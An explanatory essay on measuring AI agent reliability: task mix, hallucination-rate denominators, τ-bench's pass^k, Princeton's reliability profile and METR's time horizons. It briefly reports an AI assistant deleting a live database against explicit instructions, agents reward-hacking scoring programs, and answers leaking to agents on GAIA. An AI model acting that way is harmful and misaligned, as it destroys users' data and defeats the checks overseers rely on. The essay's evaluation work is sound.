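# Why a single error rate misleads for AI agents, and what should replace it

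## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, to complete a task. A customer-service agent, for instance, may read a complaint, look up the order in a database, check the refund policy and send the money back. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Companies now let agents modify code, manage databases and run office workflows, sometimes without a person approving each step. Buyers, regulators and researchers therefore want to know early on how often an agent fails.

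Evaluators usually measure an agent's error rate with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One attempt at one task is a run. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, and the error rate is the share that fail, so both are averages over all the runs counted. Most evaluations of agents centre on the average success rate, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). It is appealing because anyone can compare two percentages, and a developer can try to raise one.

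### The task mix

Most benchmarks contain several kinds of task, and an agent has a separate error rate within each kind, its conditional error rate. The overall figure is a weighted sum of these:

overall error rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of that kind × error rate within it)

The shares make up the task mix. The conditional error rates depend on the agent, but the mix depends on whoever wrote the test or, once the agent is in service, on what customers ask for.

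Take two invented agents that handle two kinds of request for a shop, order lookups and refunds.

| | Success on lookups | Success on refunds | Overall, 90% lookups | Overall, 50% lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98% | 80% | 96.2% | 89% |
| Agent B | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

When nine requests in ten are lookups and the rest are refunds, A has the lower error rate, at 3.8% against B's 5.5%. If refunds rise to half of the requests, A's rate rises to 11% and B's to 7.5%, so B now has the lower rate even though neither agent has changed. B's rate rises less because its error rates on lookups and refunds are closer together. If r is the share of refunds, A's error rate in per cent is 2 + 18r and B's is 5 + 5r, so the two agents tie at r = 3/13, or about 23% refunds. A shop can choose between them if it knows which side of 23% its share of refunds is on, but not from the overall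 percentages alone.

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the conditional rates, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If one agent beats another on every kind of task, it also has the better overall rate on any mix they share, but the order can reverse when they are tested on different mixes. Suppose the maker of B improves it on both tasks, to 96% success on lookups and 91% on refunds, then tests it on an even mix. The new version scores 93.5%, one point below the 94.5% that the old version scored when nine in ten tasks were lookups.

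The same thing happens with real scores. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both got 78% on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half, Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. Averaging the halves gives the published scores of 68% and 64%. If nine in ten questions had tested reasoning, the scores would have been nearly equal, at 76% and 75.2%.

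Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index applies the weighted sum to whole tests. In late October 2026 the company added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had entered the index in fourth place only a week earlier and lost that place after the update. Its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi had the best score of any model, 67%, on one test of work in a computer terminal, but it scored only 34% on a new test of scientific work, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. The new test carries 15% of the weight, so it accounts for about four of the twelve points.

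### Wrong out of how many?

An error rate is a fraction whose denominator may not include every run. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A reader could easily mistake the 59% for the share of all questions that Astra gets wrong.

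It means something else. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partial answers and questions that the model declined to attempt. Every question that the model answered correctly drops out of the count. To get the share of all questions that drew a wrong answer, one has to multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly:

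wrong answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports the accuracy and hallucination rate of two models on the version of the test in use that September. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50% and 15%. These figures give four different error rates for each model, all based on the same answers (the third row ignores partial answers).

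| What counts as an error, and out of what | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answer, out of all questions | 37% | 50% |
| Wrong answer, out of all questions | 19% | 7.5% |
| Wrong answer, out of answers given | 23% | 13% |
| Wrong answer, out of questions not answered correctly | 51% | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead in the top row and behind in the other three. Someone who will check every answer may prefer the model that answers more questions correctly, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them should look at the share of given answers that are wrong.

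*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests reward guessing, since a guess is sometimes right and an admission of ignorance never is. The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which isolates what the model does when it lacks the answer. As a general error rate, though, it can rise when a model improves. A model that answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives the same 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 50%.

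A hallucination rate also depends on the questions in the test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by late October, on a revised version of the test, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon's rate had dropped to about a quarter of its September level, while Astra's had barely changed. The new questions are the most likely cause, but outsiders couldn't distinguish their effect from that of an unannounced change to Argon.

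### What engineers mean by reliability

Engineers who build pumps, aircraft and reactors use the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. They often write it as R(t), the probability of no failure up to time t. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this definition to AI and argues that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, meaning what a system can do. Besides a percentage, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use.

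Each part of the definition is fairly easy to fill in for a pump. But in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research at Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI industry lacks "even a good definition of reliability" for agents.

The intended function is the hardest part to define. If an agent pays the right refund to the right customer but skips the required identity check, Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure. They would also count unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and even correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. But they treat an agent as having behaved reliably if it notices a gap in its information and hands the case to a person. Many benchmarks pass the refund and fail the handoff, because they check only whether the task got done. Two testers could therefore report quite different error rates for the same hundred runs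 without either making a mistake.

The stated period is also hard to apply to agents. A pump's exposure to failure is naturally measured in the hours it runs. An agent might work for ten seconds or a whole day, and its exposure could be measured in tasks, hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues observe that operators rarely record any of these, which leaves failure counts with nothing to divide them by. Forty botched refunds in a month is a failure rate of 40% for a shop that issues a hundred refunds, but 0.004% for one that issues a million.

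The stated conditions have to cover who uses the agent, what they ask, which tools it has and how all of this may change over time. Other industries record such conditions in an operational profile (a list of the situations a system meets, with the probability of each) or, for automated vehicles, an operational design domain (the conditions within which the vehicle is designed to work). An agent that accepts any request in ordinary language has no such obvious boundary. Its developers also keep changing it, and a new prompt, model or tool can invalidate earlier test results. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest whatever the change affects.

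### What else disappears into the average

The task mix is the easiest omission to put into a formula, but an error rate also leaves out how much results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times, and each succeeds in 90 of the 100 runs. The first fails one task every time and never fails the others, while the second fails once on each task, unpredictably. A company can give the task the first agent fails to a person and trust the agent with the rest, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues include this variation in a reliability profile that also covers changed conditions, predictability and the harm done by failures.

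A single error rate also leaves out the effect of task length. If an agent fails on 5% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of day-long ones, its error rate on a benchmark of mostly ten-minute tasks will be close to 5%. A firm that wants to delegate day-long tasks will learn very little from that figure.

An error rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of testing and use a distribution shift. This can be a change in the mix of tasks, or a change in other conditions while the tasks stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at its maximum effort setting and 35 at low effort, for a tenth of the cost, so a buyer who chooses low effort to save money gets much worse performance than the published score indicates. Performance can also vary between providers of the same model. Many providers sell access to the same downloadable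 models, and in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 such services did worse than the company's own copy of the model by a statistically clear margin. Providers compress models and cap output length to save money, and they sometimes introduce bugs.

Severity may be the most serious omission. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a success rate, that is one failed run, the same as a date in the wrong format. For the shop's two agents, if a failed lookup costs $1 and a failed refund costs $50, multiplying each term of the weighted sum by its cost gives the expected loss per request. On the mix with nine lookups in ten, A loses about $1.02 per request and B about 55 cents, even though A has the better success rate.

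### What a single figure can do

The error rate is still useful for comparing systems on one fixed test. If they all use the same scaffold and settings, the overall figure ranks them fairly for that test's mix of tasks. The ranking can be quite stable. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its factual questions and keeps the others private, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991. Some of that agreement is by design, because the company selected the public questions to match the private ones. Still, a model that does well on one sample of such questions will very probably do well on another similar sample.

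The sample has to be large enough. If A's 3.8% error rate came from 500 independent runs, the usual 95% margin would be about 1.7 percentage points either way. A's lead over B on that mix is also 1.7 points, so it could easily be luck. With 5,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about half a point. Repeating questions also helps. When Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 repeats per question on a test of reading long documents, the average margin narrowed from 4.7 points to 2.6. But more runs don't correct for a mix that differs from the buyer's own.

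A single error rate can also track change over time if the test stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the previous model, and a modest rise in accuracy. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, but that does not distort this comparison. The new model had fewer such questions and guessed wrongly on a smaller share of them, so its wrong answers must also have fallen as a share of all questions.

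Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection to their work that error rates could become so low that an agent's other qualities stop mattering. They think this would require a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for an agent working alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. The error rate would probably also need to be low for every kind of task. The total is a weighted sum, so if every kind has an error rate below 0.1%, no change in the mix of tasks can push the total above 0.1%. An average of 0.1% doesn't guarantee this, because the thousand failures it allows in a million requests could all belong to one rare kind of request that the agent gets wrong every time.

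## Running the same task many times: τ-bench and the Princeton reliability profile

An agent that fails the same tasks every time calls for different precautions from one that fails at random. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by running each task several times. Few did so before *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark and a measure based on repeated runs. Researchers at Princeton University later used part of that benchmark to build a much broader profile of how agents behave.

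### A customer, a policy and a database

Each τ-bench task is a customer-service conversation. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent can't see those instructions, so it has to ask. It has tools for reading and changing a company's database, and a written policy on what it may do. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 1,000 orders, while the airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

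In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts and process the return.

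When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The run succeeds only if both are right. This makes scoring fast and objective, provided each task has only one correct outcome. To check that, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with low success rates. They acknowledge that the program can pass a run it should fail. For example, an agent that processes Mei's return without first getting her confirmation breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

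### Two ways to count repeated runs

Programmers already had a measure for repeated attempts called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits work such as coding, where a developer can generate several programs, test them and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, again averaged over tasks.

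If an evaluator runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimates are:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so this task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. Every pair contains at least one success, so the task contributes 1 to pass@2. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

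Two agents can both average 80% in different ways. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same eight tasks in ten | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Every task with probability 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% | over 99.9% |

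The second agent scores far lower on pass^8 and far higher on pass@8. Which measure matters depends on whether someone can check the results and try again.

If the next eight customers bring tasks drawn at random, the chance of serving them all without a failure is 0.8^8, or 17%, for both agents. Pass^8 does not measure this chance, because it covers repeated attempts at the same task. The first agent's advantage is that its failures are repeatable, so a company can plan around them.

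### Scores since 2024

The best agent in the original tests ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and succeeded in 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was just under 25%. The drop from 61% means that some of its failures were random. Others were concentrated in particular tasks, because pass^8 would have been only about 2% if the agent had the same 61% chance of success on every task.

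Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail runs. In just over half, the agent gave the customer wrong information or entered a wrong detail in a tool call. In a quarter it chose the wrong action, often because it had overlooked a rule, and in most of the rest it completed only part of a request. When they removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell 22.4 points on the airline tasks, which have intricate baggage and cancellation rules, but only 4.4 on retail, where common sense is often enough.

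These scores are now out of date, and the benchmark has had two successors. τ²-bench added telecom support, where *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the customer and the agent can use tools. τ³-bench added banking and voice. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate to show how much of an agent's success remains when tasks are repeated.

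That ratio varied widely between models in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 46% and a pass^20 of 12%, a ratio of about a quarter. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 58% and a pass^20 of 47%, a ratio of about 80%. Astra ranked fifth on success rate but second on pass^20, just behind Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3, by contrast, solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but its pass^20 was under 18%.

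Even these figures are slightly high, because the benchmark's makers estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore adds 0.36 instead of 0. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them passed every time. Measurements of consistency can also vary. The study measured Anthropic's Sonnet twice under the same configuration, first on 87 tasks and then on 50 of them. Results varied between repeats on 25% of tasks in the first campaign and 46% in the second. A random draw of 50 tasks should have contained about 13 that varied, but the second campaign found 23. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) supplements pass^k with paired statistical tests. These tests compare an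 agent's results on each task before and after a change, and help separate real improvements from this kind of noise.

### Twelve measurements in place of one

Repeated runs capture only one way agents can be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues sorted what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries measure into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They present these dimensions as a way to measure agents now, not as a replacement for the formal definition of reliability that engineers use.

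The final version of their paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested each model on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Their protocol is five runs per task, with the models' randomness setting at zero where users can control it.

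**Consistency** has four metrics. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it runs a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², so five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, and four successes score 0.36. The second metric compares how often the agent uses each type of action in different runs, and the third compares the order of those actions. The fourth measures how much the cost, time and number of tool calls vary between runs.

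The outcome formula corrects the preprint's version, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The new formula's scores still depend on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because results from a few runs often look more uniform than the agent's underlying behavior.

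**Robustness** compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1

The first test rephrases the instructions. GPT-4o writes five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, and the simulated customer keeps up that style throughout the conversation. The second changes the format of the data and tools, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. The third injects faults into tool calls, such as timeouts, server errors and truncated responses.

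**Predictability** concerns whether an agent knows when it has probably failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely those ratings match its actual success rate, and discrimination measures whether it gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

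Here confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

**Safety** has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, and the other measures how severe the violations are. GPT-4o judges both from the whole conversation, so it can catch an agent that skips an identity check but still leaves the database correct.

Princeton University's *Methodology* gives the formula for the overall score:

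overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally. Robustness is the mean of its three tests, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Safety is left out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare but severe failures. If safety were included, an agent that deletes a database once in a thousand runs could offset that failure with steadier resource use.

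### What 15 models scored

The researchers publish their results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard. The newest model on the dashboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so there are no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Four of the models in the table come from Princeton University's *Provider*, *Benchmark* and *Agent* pages and from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. "Airline" means the 26 airline tasks left after the researchers excluded faulty ones.

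| Model and test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
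| Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The best evidence is consistency, which rose only from 0.59 to 0.61 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 while accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled. Agents also tend to repeat the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.53 for the consistency of their order.

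A high consistency score can mean that an agent always fails. The least accurate model on GAIA answered 13% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79% correctly. This may partly explain the paper's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The airline scores can be used to estimate how many tasks a model solved on every run. The figures in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* fit three runs per task better than the five in the paper. With 26 tasks, three runs each makes 78 runs, and 62 successes would give the listed accuracy of 79.5%. Five runs each makes 130, and no whole number of successes gives that percentage. With three runs per task, the outcome consistency of 0.829 means that five tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time,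 for a pass^3 of about 70%. The same arithmetic gives GPT-5.2 a pass^3 of 46% to 50%.

Among the robustness tests, the models differed most on rephrasing. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA when the questions were rephrased casually, which would take it from 47% to about 32%. GPT-5.5 kept 91% on GAIA and lost nothing on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent has fewer ways to act on a misreading with the airline tools, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead it to run an entirely different web search. GPT-4o could also have caused some of the loss by dropping or blurring details when it rephrased the questions.

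Injected faults did much less damage. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. But the test seems to have been mild. In the paper's pseudocode, one tool call in five has a fault, and the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the actual code matches the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

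In predictability, calibration improved more than discrimination. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 for calibration on GAIA but only 0.57 for discrimination, where random ratings would score 0.5, so its confidence would be little help in deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score was 0.80, but it would have scored about 0.84 by stating 79% confidence on every question. Under that strategy, the Brier score also rises with accuracy, from 0.75 for an agent that is right half the time to 0.91 for one that is right 90% of the time. The predictability score is therefore less independent of accuracy than the researchers intend their metrics to be.

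Recent models were safer on the airline tasks, but GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule in about 6% of runs. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

All of these measurements depend on the benchmark marking runs correctly. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuadron and others that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A perfectly competent agent would fail some of these tasks every time.

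Two pages of the dashboard, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show the effect on GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Its accuracy was 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones, which implies that it passed only about 34% of its runs on the faulty tasks. Predictability rose from 0.65 to 0.78, because an agent that solves a task and says so confidently looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency rose much less, from 0.67 to 0.70, and robustness and safety barely moved. (Both sets of scores use the old consistency formula.)

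GAIA had the opposite problem. The Princeton team found three ways agents could get the correct answers: the answers were in a file that agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the answer key. The team closed all three before producing the final results. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed either benchmark's problem, and both problems would also have affected the reliability metrics.

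### The new single score

The profile takes twelve measurements and averages most of them into an overall score. Steady running costs and tolerance of typos have no common unit, so the equal weights in that score are a choice, and a different choice can change the ranking. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.78, but Gemini is well ahead on consistency. If consistency counted for half of the score and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, Gemini would lead by 0.77 to 0.74. The overall score also doesn't show where an improvement came from. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are 0.07 apart on GAIA, and most of that gap comes from robustness, chiefly because GPT-5.2 handled injected faults so badly. Switching to the newer model would give users almost no improvement in consistency.

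The dashboard's main ranking also averages the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 gets 0.84, the average of 0.89 on airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA. Averaging is harder to defend for safety, because every model scored at least 0.99 on GAIA. Including GAIA raises GPT-5.5's safety score from 0.96 to 0.98, even though a customer-service firm learns nothing from GAIA about how the model handles refunds.

Even a separate safety score can still hide severe violations, because it averages them with minor ones. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with violations and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the worst kind in 1% of runs. A separate limit on severe violations would distinguish the two agents.

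The severity ratings come from a single judge, GPT-4o, which is an old model for auditing agents from 2026. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that model judges have reliability problems of their own, and they plan to have people validate the ratings. The conversion from ratings to weights is also debatable. The judge's instructions rate exposing personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, which gives it half the weight of destroying data.

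The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow base. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot. *HAL*, another Princeton project and a general leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on a different benchmark when the team replaced its own scaffold with one using Anthropic's Claude Code. The clean airline set also has only 26 tasks. If these are a sample of all such tasks, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench's tasks take only minutes, so repeating them reveals little about longer work.

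### Would better models make this unnecessary?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to their approach. One is that reliability is redundant, since a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can safely report full confidence. They agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, just as a classifier that makes no errors can't be unfair to any group. But they expect agents to keep falling short of 100% because researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks.

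For outcome consistency, we can calculate how quickly the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, the consistency score can be anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so measuring it is very informative. At 99%, it can't fall below 0.96. But for a firm that repeats each task 100 times, pass^100 could still be 99% if the failures all fall on the same tasks, or 37% if they are spread evenly. High accuracy therefore makes measuring consistency separately unnecessary only for those who need a modest number of successes in a row. It doesn't guarantee robustness in the same way, because an agent can score 99% on a benchmark's own wording and much less when customers phrase the tasks themselves.

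The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the dimensions, leave some out or treat them purely as diagnostic information. This is a good answer for the separate metrics, particularly those that compare sequences of actions, but a less convincing one for the overall score, since a ranking with fixed weights suits only users who would choose those weights. The objection is weaker for outcome consistency, because few people want an agent to succeed at random. However, an agent that always fails gets a perfect outcome consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate.

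## Success by task length: METR's time horizon

A τ-bench conversation lasts minutes, and an agent that handles it well may still fail at a day's work. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced a measure that ties an agent's success to the length of the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent's own speed doesn't affect its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

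METR's chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law and that it helped the campaign to slow AI development. For a buyer, the curve behind each horizon is more useful than the chart because it gives a conditional error rate for every task length.

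### Timing people and scoring agents

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

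For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

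The people METR hires start with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then runs the agent six independent times on each task (earlier evaluations typically had eight runs). Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model may process, and the scoring program marks it as a pass or a fail. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a pass by exploiting the scoring program without doing the job, and the reviewers correct those scores.

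### The curve and its two parameters

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR set out the formula, which simplifies to:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task for a person, and h and β are the two numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

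odds of success = (h/t)^β

Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If β is 0.6, each doubling cuts the odds by about a third.

To find the horizon at any success rate p, set the odds to p/(1 − p) and solve for t:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. For 80% success, (1 − p)/p is one quarter, and one quarter to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.099 × 12 hours, or about 71 minutes. METR's March estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were close to these numbers: 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

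| Success rate required | Longest task, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

A firm can also use the curve to calculate an overall error rate for its own mix of task lengths. The same agent should succeed on 93% of ten-minute tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks. If nine tasks in ten take ten minutes and the rest take four hours, its overall error rate is about 10%. If the two lengths are equally common, it is about 21%.

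METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups all tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

A task's length leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model, so a 50% success rate at the horizon can combine tasks the model always passes with tasks it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all the runs of a task had the same result. The researchers would expect about 60% if the chance of success depended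 only on length and each run were independent.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The 20 seconds in the table comes from the formula, and no test confirms it. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the measure's main authors, wrote in January 2026 that the data can't support a 99% horizon.

One obstacle is that METR has too few tasks. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, and it has 228 in total. Even 300 would leave some uncertainty, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing them all. The tasks also need to be diverse, or the test could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in use.

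Faulty tasks matter more as the required success rate rises. If 2% of the tasks are broken or have wrong answer keys, no honest agent can score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Kwa wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to have such errors. Few benchmarks are likely to meet that standard. In τ-bench, for example, almost half of the original airline tasks had errors.

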